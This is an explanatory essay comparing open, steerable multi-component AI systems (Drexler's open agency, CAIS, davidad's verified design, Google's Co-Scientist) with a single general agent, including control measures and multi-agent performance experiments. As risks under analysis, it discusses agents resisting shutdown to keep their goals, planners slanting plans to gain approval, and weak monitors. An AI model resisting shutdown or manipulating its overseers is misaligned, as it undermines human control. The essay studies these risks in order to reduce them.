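# Open, steerable AI systems or a single general agent: practical value and risk

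## The two designs and the claim that separates them

A unitary general agent is a single AI system, competent in most domains, that pursues a goal by making and carrying out its own plans. An open agency is an organisation of AI systems in separate roles. Some systems propose plans and others criticise them, people choose a plan, and further systems carry out limited parts of it while monitors watch the results. The term "open agency" comes from Eric Drexler, who claims that this design can deliver the practical benefits people hope to get from a unitary agent, at lower risk.

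"Open" here means that people can inspect the system's plans and internal messages and can interrupt its work. It does not mean open-source, since a company could run an open agency on secret models, and a hobbyist could build an opaque agent from a published model. "Steerable" means that people can change the goals and plans midway without the system resisting.

### Models, agents and general intelligence

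A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given a prompt, it generates a continuation. Drexler stresses in *The Open Agency Model* (2023) that a model in this raw form does not seek goals, since the same prompt yields many different outputs and users discard most of them.

In reinforcement learning, developers let a system attempt a task, score the result, and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) described this as a technique for developing systems and said it can produce a limited service. He said he would worry about a reinforcement learner let loose on the internet to maximise money with no checks in place.

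An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to bring about a goal. The boundary is blurry, as Drexler acknowledged in the talk. He calls a system an agent if it plans, interacts with the world and makes most sense as something directed toward goals. A self-driving car meets that test, but a translation program does not. Drexler gave the example of a translator with more knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology than any human, since all of that improves translations. It would still not be an agent, because it only takes in one string of characters and puts out another.

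Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), calls it "human-level". This definition sets a standard of competence but doesn't specify who holds the goals. Many people still take "AGI" to mean an agent, so Drexler prefers to avoid the term.

The difference between a model and a system also matters. The model is the trained network, and the system is everything engineers build around it: the instructions, the memory, the tools it can call, the program that runs it repeatedly, the permissions, and often other models. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" as a model but allows that it "might involve several interacting models" (*The Adolescence of Technology*). The same model can be used in a chatbot that only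 answers questions and in an agent that works unattended for hours. Drexler's proposal concerns systems. He writes that the open agency "describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill those roles", so a single very capable model could in principle fill all of them.

### Four properties that come apart

Arguments about agents tend to treat several separate properties as one. It helps to distinguish these properties before asking which of them matter for safety.

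The two designs differ in who sets the goal and how long it lasts. In the picture of AI that Drexler opposes, the agent has its own goal and may resist changes to it. In an open agency, a person gives the goal in a prompt, and a new prompt leads to a new plan. How long the goal lasts matters as much as who sets it, since a person can give a system a goal for an afternoon or for ten years.

Letting people read a plan before anything acts on it is valuable, but it does not by itself distinguish the two designs. Drexler points out that in an open agency the plan has to be legible at least to the components that will execute it and, with caveats, to humans. A reader commenting under *The Open Agency Model* rightly objected that any sensible developer would make a unitary system write out its plans too, and that a written plan is not enough unless somebody also examines what goes on inside the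 network.

A third property is separation, meaning that different systems do the planning, the judging and the acting. A legible plan helps little if only the system that wrote it can judge it. Drexler treats a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection, which assumes that someone other than the planner can reject it.

Finally, tasks differ in whether they are bounded, meaning that they have a stated end, a budget and a limited scope of permitted action. Even a large task, such as building a factory, can be bounded. Bounds limit the damage an agent can do. They also leave it with far fewer reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, which open-ended goals tend to encourage (the thesis of instrumental convergence).

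Four familiar kinds of system show how freely these properties combine.

| Case | Who sets the goal, and for how long? | Can people read the plan before action? | Do different systems plan, judge and act? | Is the task bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Developers fix the task; a user supplies one protein at a time | There is no plan, only a predicted shape | Yes: the program predicts, scientists judge and act | Yes: one input, one output |
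| Chatbot | The user, message by message | Yes: where it gives advice, the answer is the plan | Yes: the model proposes, the user judges and acts | Yes: one reply at a time |
| Coding agent | The user, for a task of minutes or hours | Sometimes, if the user asks for a plan and reviews it | Usually not: one model plans, edits files and decides when it has finished | Only as far as the user sets an end, a budget and permissions |
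| Swarm of agents given one goal | An operator, once; the agents then set one another's sub-goals | Rarely: messages pass faster than people can read them | In part: copies do different jobs, but nothing independent judges | Only if the operator limits the swarm as a whole |

The chatbot is closer to an open agency than it looks, because it proposes options, a person picks one, and the person or some other program carries it out. Drexler says that people often use AI this way already, and he argues that the pattern scales.

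The coding agent is the difficult case because its place in the table depends on its settings. It is fairly open when the user requires a plan, reads it and approves each command. If the same user turns off approvals and leaves it to run unattended, it becomes a small unitary agent, even though the underlying model hasn't changed.

The swarm is not an open agency, even though it contains many agents and may include specialists and reviewers. All its members, including the reviewers, serve a single standing goal, and nobody outside the swarm chooses among its plans. Drexler groups an "equivalent collective system" with a single dominant agent. The number of agents therefore doesn't determine which design a system follows. One model that fills several roles, with people choosing between the stages, is closer to his design than a thousand models pursuing one objective on their own.

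### From "tool AI" to "steerable superintelligence"

The claim predates the technology it is now applied to. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections, reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute assumed a very capable AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it, and deceiving anyone would serve no purpose.

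Karnofsky described the agent and the tool as two-step programs with the same first step, which is to calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers can choose the tool wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution, and Karnofsky thought they could do so for practically all existing software. He said he was less sure that intelligence itself can always be divided this way. He wrote that an AGI in tool mode could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than one in agent mode.

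Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, disagreed in a comment under the original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He wrote that a failure in a sufficiently advanced tool would look mostly like a failure in a sufficiently advanced agent, though he did not rule out some difference in safety. His longer answer, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, renamed the idea "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", which made clear that such a tool still does the planning. Another commenter identified what may be the weakest point in the Google Maps analogy. Drivers can see where the directions lead, but most of the benefit of a superhuman planner would come from plans too complicated for its users to understand, and following such a plan step by step is not really checking it. Gwern's later *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* raised a different worry, that tools would turn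 into agents.

Drexler's version answers some of this by adding parts. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that grew out of documents he had circulated since December 2016, starts from how people produce AI. They do it through research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can automate piece by piece. The result is a growing collection of AI services, each delivering a bounded result with bounded time and resources. One of these services is building new services. Drexler called the collection Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. Unlike Karnofsky's tool AI, CAIS has plenty of room for agents, but they are products made for particular jobs, and general capability belongs to the collection as a whole.

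That report predates the language models most people now associate with AI. By 2023 Drexler could point to broadly competent systems that responded to prompts and had no evident goals of their own, and *The Open Agency Model* rebuilt the argument around them. The emphasis moved from how developers produce AI to how an organisation might use it on a large project, where generators propose plans, critics assess them, people decide, and agents carry out the decisions.

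Since 2025 Drexler has made the same case for systems well beyond human ability. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (January 2025) argues that people do not have to trust entities smarter than themselves. His later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, uses the phrase "steerable superintelligence" and treats intelligence as a resource that people direct through structured workflows. In it he accepts that a system persistently pursuing unbounded goals would favour gaining resources and preserving itself, but he disputes that high capability has to come in that form.

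Drexler also sees recent engineering as support for his view, since developers increasingly build compound systems out of several models and tools. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because having many components doesn't determine who chooses the plan. A coding agent is also a compound system, and so is the swarm in the table.

### "No compelling value"

Drexler states the claim most fully in chapter 12 of the 2019 report, "AGI agents offer no compelling value". He begins with two reasons people give for thinking that such agents are bound to arrive. Self-improving AI might produce them almost unavoidably, or they might be so uniquely valuable that nobody could resist building them.

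He uses his account of automated research to argue against the idea that self-improvement leads to agents. If AI systems speed up the design, training and testing of other AI systems, the technology improves itself in a loop, and no single system in the loop needs to rewrite itself or want anything.

On value, he argues that people want AI to perform services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft, proving a theorem or disarming an opponent, and that no single service needs every competence an AI could have. To keep up with new demands, society needs a general ability to add competences, which is what developing new services amounts to. The collection of services can therefore cover whatever the agent would cover. Both designs contain the same functions, but the agent hides them inside one system that modifies itself, while CAIS places them in separate components with visible connections.

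Drexler bases his case for safety on the visible connections. Developers can test a component by itself, restrict what information it receives and retains, cap its computing resources, and leave it unchanged once it works. They can also commission competing designs and have independent systems attack them. These checks depend on real differences between the checkers, which Drexler thinks CAIS supplies more naturally than a set of very similar general agents would.

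In Chapter 12, Drexler argues against *self-modifying* agents, largely by showing that nobody needs a system that rewrites itself. This argument doesn't fully cover the present debate, because an agent can be general, hold its own long-running goal and act on its own plans while the model inside it stays frozen. The case against self-modification doesn't apply to such an agent. *The Open Agency Model* addresses this by dropping the focus on self-modification and opposing the "opaque, unitary agent" in general. This broader claim needs testing, and it has three parts.

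The capability claim is that an organisation of bounded services, with people choosing among plans, can do whatever a unitary general agent can do. In one sense this is true by definition. Drexler says that the "C" in CAIS means in effect what the "G" in AGI means, so anyone who thinks an agent could offer more has either misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible. Its feasibility depends on how much dividing the work and waiting for people would slow the work, add to its cost and reduce its quality. Drexler grants that unitary agents may be efficient and unproblematic at narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving. He claims that services have the advantage in long projects that take many skills, such as developing a drug.

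The risk claim, that the open design is safer, could be true even if the capability claim is false, because a slower system may still be safer. Drexler qualifies the risk claim by saying that the features of CAIS "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling AGI. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

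The incentive claim is that people with practical aims have little reason to build the agent. It depends heavily on the capability claim, and the two designs have to be nearly equal in capability, because a small advantage in speed that might not matter to a drug developer could matter a great deal to an army. Drexler still expects curiosity and old ambitions to keep people working towards AGI agents. He thinks they will probably succeed "unless actively prevented", and that advanced AI services will make the job easier. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, takes him to mean that agents need not be on the critical path to transformative AI, and notes that he says little about when people would want agents anyway. That omission matters because an open agency, even if it is capable and safe, does not protect anyone from an agent that someone else builds.

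## How an open agency carries out a task

Drexler lists building a factory among the tasks that suit an open agency, but he does not develop the example. Suppose a company wants a plant to make batteries for buses. The roles described here come from Drexler, but the company, the sums and the mishaps are fictional.

### A battery factory, step by step

The managers begin with a prompt asking for 20,000 battery packs a year from one of two sites, within three years and for no more than £300 million. This step has to turn the prompt into a specification precise enough to plan from. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) sketches an engineering system in which one program discusses the request with its users and another turns the result into a formal description. Ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible requirements go back to the users. The managers lose almost nothing by stopping here,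 since nothing has happened yet. The main danger is that they leave something out. For example, later steps won't have to protect the river beside the second site if nobody mentions it.

Several generative models then receive the specification, along with maps, prices and building codes, and each returns one or more plans. One plan might use robots throughout, while another might refit an old car plant. The models can't spend money or hire contractors, so a bad plan has no effect until somebody adopts it, and the managers can reject every plan. But the plans may share a mistake, such as an outdated figure for the power supply, and a model may slant its plan so that people pick it.

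Drexler's answer to the slanting is for developers to score each plan on what it would be worth if the company carried it out. Suppose a plan would be worth 10 if carried out and nothing if the managers refused it, and they have a 50% chance of accepting. If developers score the planner on results, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 = 5, and flattering language that lifts the chance of acceptance to 90% raises the score to 9. Under Drexler's method, the score is 10 either way, so flattery doesn't raise it. In practice, this value is hard to measure because nobody sees the results of plans that managers turned down. Drexler also expects competition between developers to favour pleasing advice over helpful advice.

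Separate critics compare the plans. One might simulate a fire in the storage hall, and another might look for a supplier who could delay the whole project. A critic can send a plan back but can't put one into action. Critics that share the planners' model or data may miss the same flaws the planners missed.

The managers now see perhaps four plans, with costs, risks and objections. They approve one, ask for changes or drop the project, and they release money only for the first stage. People do most of their steering here, but a commenter under *The Open Agency Model* pointed out that a choice alone conveys little information. Picking one of four plans conveys two bits. Even picking one of four billion proposals would convey only 32 bits, while each proposal runs to thousands of bytes. The commenter recommended repeated feedback instead, which the managers give when they ask for changes. Reading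 plans properly also takes time, and a tired committee may approve whatever the critics ranked first.

Task systems each carry out part of the approved plan. One receives an order to design the foundations of the main hall by 1 March, with a fixed computing budget, access to the ground survey and no authority to sign contracts. It returns drawings and shuts down. Another places orders with suppliers, up to a limit that the bank enforces. The managers can cancel any order, and the site engineer can refuse to pour concrete. Much of the ordinary trouble will come at the handoffs, for instance when nobody tells the foundation designer that the heavy machines have moved to the other end of the hall. Another commenter saw a deeper problem in the strong pressure on every part of such an organisation to win a larger budget.

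Monitors follow the work through invoices, sensors, photographs and logs, and they send people reports and alarms. These records should come from a source other than the task system, because otherwise the monitor only checks what that system reports about its own work. The company may also let a monitor suspend a task until a person reviews it. People soon ignore a monitor that raises too many false alarms, but a lack of alarms may mean that the monitor is missing problems.

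In the eighth month, a monitor reports that the ground is wetter than the survey showed. The managers put this into a new prompt, the planning models return revised plans, and the critics review them. The managers can also end the project. Changing course is easy for the planning models, which just answer the new prompt, but harder for everyone else, because the company has poured some of the concrete and the manager who chose the site may be reluctant to accept the monitor's report.

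### The same factory under a unitary agent

A unitary agent could start from the same request, but one system would then handle every step. It would consider plans, pick one by its own estimate, open accounts with suppliers, hire contractors and adjust when the ground turned out to be wet. A sensible developer would make it write its plan down, but the same system would also judge the plan, spend the money and report on progress.

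When one system with a single memory both designs and builds, less information gets lost between the two steps, and the work doesn't have to wait for a committee.

The managers can still stop the agent by freezing its accounts or shutting it down. But this stops everything at once, whereas in an open agency they can stop individual parts of the work. They also lose more by stopping the agent as the project goes on, since by the second year it may be the only one who knows how the pieces fit together. If the agent has adopted the factory as its own goal, it also has a reason to prevent people from stopping it.

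The two designs also handle mistakes differently. Suppose the specification omits the river in both cases. In the open agency, a critic, a manager or a monitor may notice the omission. In the unitary design, the system that overlooked the river also reads the early warnings, so it may miss the problem again.

### Roles, competence and constraints

In Drexler's architecture, the planners, critics and builders can be equally capable. Copies of one very capable model could plan the factory, criticize the plan, order the steel and check the invoices. The copies would differ in their instructions, what they can see and what they are allowed to do. For example, the planning copy can't spend money, and the copy that spends it has only one order to fill. A drawback for the company is that copies of a single model tend to share blind spots.

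Drexler's controls on components work from outside, so people can use them without understanding what happens inside a network. The 2019 report lists six, which he adapted from the 2015 paper.

| Control | What developers do | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge metering | Limit the information a component receives, in training and in use | Skills and plans that need facts outside the component's job |
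| Distillation | Compress a system to the smallest version that still passes its tests | Leftover knowledge or plans hidden in an opaque network |
| Checkpoint and restart | Start each task from the same saved state | A component that accumulates information from one task to the next |
| Focused curricula | Train a component on one specialty | Broad competence where a narrow one would do |
| Composition of specialists | Join narrow components to do a broad job | Dependence on one component that can do everything |
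| Optimisation as a constraint | Count computing costs and side effects against a component's score | Spare capacity for modelling and planning unrelated to the task |

Distillation needs some explanation. Drexler imagines a powerful AI system whose job is to improve other AI systems. Developers would normally ask it for a smarter system. Here they give it a set of tests and ask for a smaller one that still passes them. A specific plan for acting in the world takes a lot of information to store, and a system doesn't need it to pass a test of learning ability, so compression should tend to remove it. ("MDL" in the paper's title stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly one can describe something.)

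Drexler also argues that limiting the information a component receives limits what it can pass to the rest of the system, however it encodes its messages. For example, if the foundation designer never receives the company's bank details, it can't leak them to the purchasing system.

Some of these controls suit today's language models better than others. These models are already trained on a very large amount of text, so a company that uses one model for every role gives up much of its control over what the components know. It can still decide what each copy learns about the project, wipe that information between tasks, and limit computing time and money. The argument from optimisation has held up least well. Drexler wrote in 2019 that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, because unused skills take up resources. General models can now do some translation and some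 path planning, and developers sell one model for many jobs.

Drexler conceded in the 2015 paper that the controls cannot ensure safety by themselves, because engineers could combine harmless specialists into a system with capabilities that nobody had constrained.

### Google's Co-Scientist

Google has built a working system with much of this structure for scientific research. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents that turn a scientist's research goal into a ranked list of hypotheses. Every agent uses a Gemini 2.0 model, so the agents differ mainly in their instructions and tools.

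A Supervisor agent reads the goal, assigns work and divides up the computing time. The Generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between experts. The Reflection agent discards the obvious failures, checks the rest against published work, and breaks hypotheses into assumptions that it can examine one at a time.

The Ranking agent then runs a tournament using Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each hypothesis starts at 1200 points and gains or loses points as it wins or loses comparisons. The agent compares the top hypotheses in simulated debates of several rounds and weaker ones in a single quick comparison. An Evolution agent rewrites and combines the leaders, but each new version competes alongside the old one, so a bad rewrite can't replace a good idea. A Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses. A Meta-review agent collects recurring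 criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts for the next round. The system therefore retains a good deal during a run, though the Meta-review agent's feedback is text that people could read.

In one test, the team gave the Reflection agent, which acts as a separate critic, ideas that scientists had already published and that should have scored low for novelty. The agent's average score for them was 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one. The critic became much more useful once it could look things up, even though the underlying model was the same. This supports Drexler's emphasis on roles, although the improvement came from access to outside information, which a unitary agent could also have.

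Scientists write the research goal and can change it during the run. They can also review hypotheses or enter their own in the tournament. At the end they choose what to test. In a study of drug combinations for leukaemia, an expert clinician spent less than an hour on the first prompt, and the final review took roughly three hours. People then ran the experiments, so Co-Scientist covers only the first half of the factory example. It has no task systems that spend money, and no monitors that check what such systems built.

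The laboratory results are encouraging but early. The team asked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed 30 top-ranked candidates and chose five for testing on cells. Three inhibited the leukaemia cells, and the other two had little or no effect. One of the three, binimetinib, was not a new discovery, because it had already been through a clinical trial in leukaemia patients, with limited benefit.

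The team then asked for candidates with no earlier preclinical evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, worked. It halved growth in one leukaemia cell line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 in a non-leukaemia control line. But halving growth in two other leukaemia lines took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug was less potent against them than against the control cells. The researchers also tested seven drug combinations in two cell lines. Five were synergistic (stronger together than their separate effects would predict) in one line and three in the other.

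In a project on liver scarring, experts selected three of the targets Co-Scientist proposed, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. Microbiologists also asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that carry resistance genes spread between bacterial species, which they had already worked out but not yet published. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding.

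*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) rightly concludes only that Co-Scientist generated drug candidates that received support in cell experiments, in expert-guided settings. Experts also ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came first, but its average rank of 2.36 was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

*Nature* published the paper on 19 May 2026. Google DeepMind announced that day, in *Co-Scientist* (2026), that it would begin giving individual researchers access within weeks. Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US National Laboratories were already trying a version for organisations. Google DeepMind also reported that it had tested for misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear work, and had then built classifiers to flag unethical research goals.

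*Nature* published a paper on Robin, a similar system, on the same day. According to Nature Asia, both teams emphasised that a scientist would always be in the loop. Yet Gottweis and colleagues look forward to connecting Co-Scientist to automated laboratories in a "closed-loop, autonomous system" that generates hypotheses, tests them and learns from the results. Such a system could move from one stage to the next without a person choosing how to proceed.

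### A stricter version that relies on proof

Co-Scientist's critics give opinions, which can be wrong. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed a design that requires mathematical proof at this stage. According to a summary quoted in *Gaia Network*, a later proposal that builds on his, AI systems just short of AGI would help build a detailed simulation of the world. Developers would then train an AI within the simulation and formally verify that it respects people's coarse preferences and avoids catastrophic outcomes.

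Formal verification means proving that a system meets a written requirement in every situation that a mathematical model allows. For the battery factory, engineers might model the tanks, the valves and the river, and require that no chemical in the water ever exceed a stated level. They would reject any control program that came without a proof that it meets this requirement. An ordinary critic could miss a leak, but a valid proof rules out every leak that the model can represent, even if a clever or deceptive system wrote the program.

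The proof depends entirely on the model and the requirement. If the engineers left floods out of the model, the proof doesn't cover a flood. The word "coarse" in the summary matters because people may be able to write down a few outcomes they want to avoid even though they can't write down everything they value. Still, modelling a factory's plumbing is far easier than modelling the world around the factory, including the people in it. *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation by other writers, calls the plan ambitious and warns that understanding it fully takes extensive knowledge. That is a drawback because people have to judge whether the model is good enough.

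In March 2024 davidad added a note that his programme thesis for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, had mostly replaced the original proposal. He no longer uses "Open Agency Architecture" as a proper name, but he still considers the ARIA programme, Safeguarded AI, to be an open agency architecture. By April 2024 the *Open Agency Architecture* reference page on LessWrong, the discussion site where he had posted the proposal, also directed readers to ARIA.

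### Is the unitary agent a straw man?

A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* argued that the single opaque agent is a straw man, because any general AI will probably have several parts. The commenter added that developers could also give a mostly unitary system a budget, a deadline and human gatekeepers. Once problems become too complex for people to supervise, the commenter argued, an open agency would become much the same as the agent, a large AI system made of many components.

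Drexler's 2023 comparison makes the contrast look sharper than it has to be, because it gives the open agency budgets and readable plans, and the agent open-ended and possibly secret goals. But his case does not require the agent to lack parts, since he grants that both designs contain the same functions. "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away", he writes of engineering work in the 2019 report.

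The best reply is to define "unitary" by who has authority over the parts. In a unitary agent, one goal governs all the parts, and nobody outside can refuse the work as it passes from one part to the next. A developer who adds independent critics, enforced budgets and human approval between stages has therefore moved towards an open agency, whatever the product is called. A coding agent running with its approvals switched off already works as a unitary agent on a small scale. The prediction that the two designs will merge is harder to answer, because it will come true if people stop understanding the plans they approve, and defining roles on paper cannot prevent that.

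The commenter's other, stronger objection is that organisations also defend their goals, with corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies as examples. This responds to Drexler's claim that an agent may defend its goals, while planning models treat goals as prompts. The commenter added that a system can drift in a bad direction even when every part behaves well.

Human organisations resist change partly because their members remember past conflicts and have careers and budgets to protect. A component that starts each task from the same saved state and shuts down afterwards has much less reason to resist, as long as the company keeps it that way. Long-lived memory and standing goals would bring back some of the resistance, and the people in the agency still have careers to protect. The ants are a harder example, because a colony can defend itself without any ant understanding what it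 is defending. Drexler has therefore shown that goals are easy to change only for the planning models. Whoever builds the agency would have to test the whole organisation separately, for example by ordering a major change halfway through a project and checking whether the work changes.

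## Whether dividing the work costs performance

Researchers can test part of Drexler's capability claim directly. They have a language model do a whole task in one context, which is the text the model can read as it works. They then give the same task to several copies of the model, each with its own context, and let the copies exchange messages. If the copies do worse, the handoffs in an open agency reduce its performance. Researchers in this field call each copy an "agent", even if it acts only once.

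The test doesn't quite match the choice between a unitary agent and an open agency, because a unitary agent can also hand work to copies of itself. Better performance from divided work therefore doesn't necessarily support Drexler's case for open agencies. The experiments can measure how much handoffs reduce performance, and his case depends on that reduction being small.

### What a summary loses

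Suppose the engineer who designs the battery factory's foundations receives a one-page summary of a 200-page ground survey. An engineer with the whole survey could do at least as well, because she could write the same summary herself and then work only from that. This is the idea behind the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to language models. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context, and M a message that an agent writes from C. Then

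I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. It follows that the lowest error rate anyone could reach from C is no higher than the lowest anyone could reach from M.

The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context and that M comes entirely from C. The second assumption fails when a component looks something up or takes a measurement, because this adds information that the first agent never had. This is why the critic in Google's Co-Scientist was much better when it could search the literature.

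*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an example of evidence that is useless until agents pool all of it. Three agents each hold the result of one coin toss and must say whether the number of heads is odd. They need all three results, because any two reveal nothing about the answer. Real agents may pool their evidence badly, though. In the paper's debate on a test called Hidden Profile, agents who each held part of the evidence did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers.

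### What a long context loses

Models don't make perfect use of their context, and they often get worse as it fills. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, cite a test in which GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3 to 69.7 once the input reached 32,000 tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

They also ran a pilot on gpt-oss-20b, a small model with published weights. They wrote 100 arithmetic problems and put varying amounts of irrelevant prose in front of them, up to about 63,000 tokens. An instruction at the very top asked for the answer on a final line in a fixed format. The model got 5.5% of the answers wrong with no padding and 6% wrong with the most, but the share of replies without the required final line rose from zero to 25.5%. Of the 51 replies that omitted the line at the longest length, 47 still gave the right number.

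So the model could still do the sums but had stopped following an instruction far back in its context. This matters for steering as well as accuracy, because a unitary agent in its second year of building the factory might have the managers' original spending limits equally far back. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the instruction next to the question would fix much of the problem, though they didn't test this.

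An agent with a fresh context avoids the problem, but it still needs a summary of what has happened so far.

### A worked example

Anchan and Sen put both effects into one model, in which a task is a chain of steps and succeeds only if every step does. They measure each step by its log-loss, the negative natural logarithm of its chance of success. Log-losses add up where probabilities multiply. A log-loss of 0.01 means roughly a 1% chance of failure, and a total of 1 for the task means a 37% chance of success.

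In their example an agent reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. With c tokens in its context, its log-loss on a step is 0.002 + 0.000005c. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, and every transaction adds 400. On the first step the agent therefore has 1,400 tokens in front of it and a log-loss of 0.009, or about a 0.9% chance of failure. By step 22 the chance of failure has risen to 5%, and by step 100 it is 19%. Over L steps, the single agent's total log-loss is

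0.007L + 0.001L(L + 1).

The second part grows with the square of the length, which is what ruins the single agent on long ledgers.

Now suppose a fresh agent handles each transaction. It receives the task description and a 300-token summary from the agent before it, so with the new transaction it has 1,700 tokens in front of it and a log-loss of 0.0105. Each handoff costs a further 0.02 for whatever the summary left out. The first agent needs no summary, so the total is

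0.009 + 0.0305(L − 1).

At 21 steps the single agent is barely ahead, with a total of 0.609 against 0.619. At 22 steps the one-step agents overtake it, with 0.650 against 0.660, and both designs succeed a little over half the time. By 100 steps the gap between the two designs is large.

| Design, 100 steps | Handoffs | Log-loss from the steps | Log-loss from handoffs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
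| One agent throughout | 0 | 10.80 | 0 | 0.002% |
| A new agent every step | 99 | 1.05 | 1.98 | 5% |
| A new agent every 5 steps | 19 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 16% |
| A new agent every 10 steps | 9 | 1.94 | 0.18 | 12% |

The one-step agents lose more to handoffs than to the work itself. Agents that handle five transactions each need far fewer handoffs, and their contexts are still short. In Anchan and Sen's formula, the best number of steps per agent on a long task is the square root of twice the loss per handoff divided by the log-loss that each extra step adds. Here that is √(2 × 0.02 / 0.002), or about 4.5. With five steps per agent, the divided system overtakes the single agent at only 8 transactions.

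Anchan and Sen chose these parameters to be plausible but did not measure them, and the result is sensitive to their values. Raising the handoff cost from 0.02 to 0.05 moves the crossover for one-step agents from 22 steps to 52. If accuracy didn't fall at all as the context filled, the single agent would do better at every length, because handoffs would only reduce performance. Tran and Kiela reach this conclusion, which is correct for a model that uses its context perfectly.

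Even the best design in the table fails five times out of six, partly because the example includes no checker. Anchan and Sen also give a formula for adding one. If a step fails with probability e, the checker catches a fraction q of the failures, and a single retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, the failure rate becomes e(1 − q) + qe². With e at 1% and q at 80%, the failure rate falls to about 0.2%. A checker that shares the first agent's blind spots would catch fewer failures.

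In this model, a single agent that clears its context every five steps and continues from its own notes is equivalent to a chain of five-step agents. A developer could therefore get the same benefit inside a unitary agent, without separate roles or people making any choices.

### The measured version

Anchan and Sen then ran a real version of the ledger task with the same small model. Each ledger started with a balance of 50,000 and contained deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees, holds, releases of earlier holds, and reversals of earlier transactions. A release gave only the hold's identifier, so the agent had to find the amount earlier in its context or in a handoff note. One system used a single growing conversation. In the other, a fresh agent took over every five transactions with a note of about 300 tokens listing the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions.

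On this task, the single agent failed on 2.7% of steps when its context held fewer than 2,000 tokens and on 71% when it held more than 36,000. Every step depended on what came before it, whereas the padding in the pilot was irrelevant.

They measured the performance lost in a handoff separately by having the model process twelve transactions and then do the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. Excluding fees, it failed on 5.2% of steps when it continued the conversation and on 2.0% when it started from the standard note, even though the note held less information. After correcting for the shorter context, they estimated the loss from the handoff at 0.036 per five-step block, with a wide margin of error that included zero.

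From these measurements they calculated how often each system should succeed, and then compared the predictions with 100 ledgers at each of three lengths.

| Transactions | One agent: predicted | One agent: observed | Five-step agents: predicted | Five-step agents: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

These figures exclude the percentage fees, because one early mistake in the balance makes every later fee wrong too. The divided system also did better on the stricter test of whether the final balance was exactly right, with 64% against 49% at 20 transactions and 10% against 0% at 100.

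The predictions are good, and few studies of this kind make any. But Anchan and Sen chose their analysis method only after all the runs were complete. They placed the crossover at 10 transactions but never tested a ledger that short, so they haven't observed the single agent winning where they predict it would. They also tested only one small model on one task. A larger model with a flatter accuracy curve would cross over at a longer ledger, perhaps a much longer one.

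### When both sides get the same budget

A group of agents usually generates far more text than one agent does, and models tend to do better when they generate more. A fair comparison has to separate that effect from the effect of dividing the work.

Tran and Kiela limited the number of "thinking" tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning before it answers. They tested Qwen3, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and two Gemini 2.5 models on questions that require several linked facts. They compared a single agent with five multi-agent arrangements, including a chain of workers, a debate, and a set of independent workers with a judge. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct, the chain 37.9% and the debate 38.8%. With 10,000, the single agent averaged 42.6% and the debate 42.0%. Debate was often ahead for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions.

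In tests with Qwen3, they also deliberately corrupted the context. The single agent still outperformed the chain when 30% of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but the chain was clearly better at 70%. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent kept its lead throughout. Dividing the work seems to help most when the context is badly corrupted, rather than merely long. Their questions were also short and text-only, so the single agent was unlikely to lose track.

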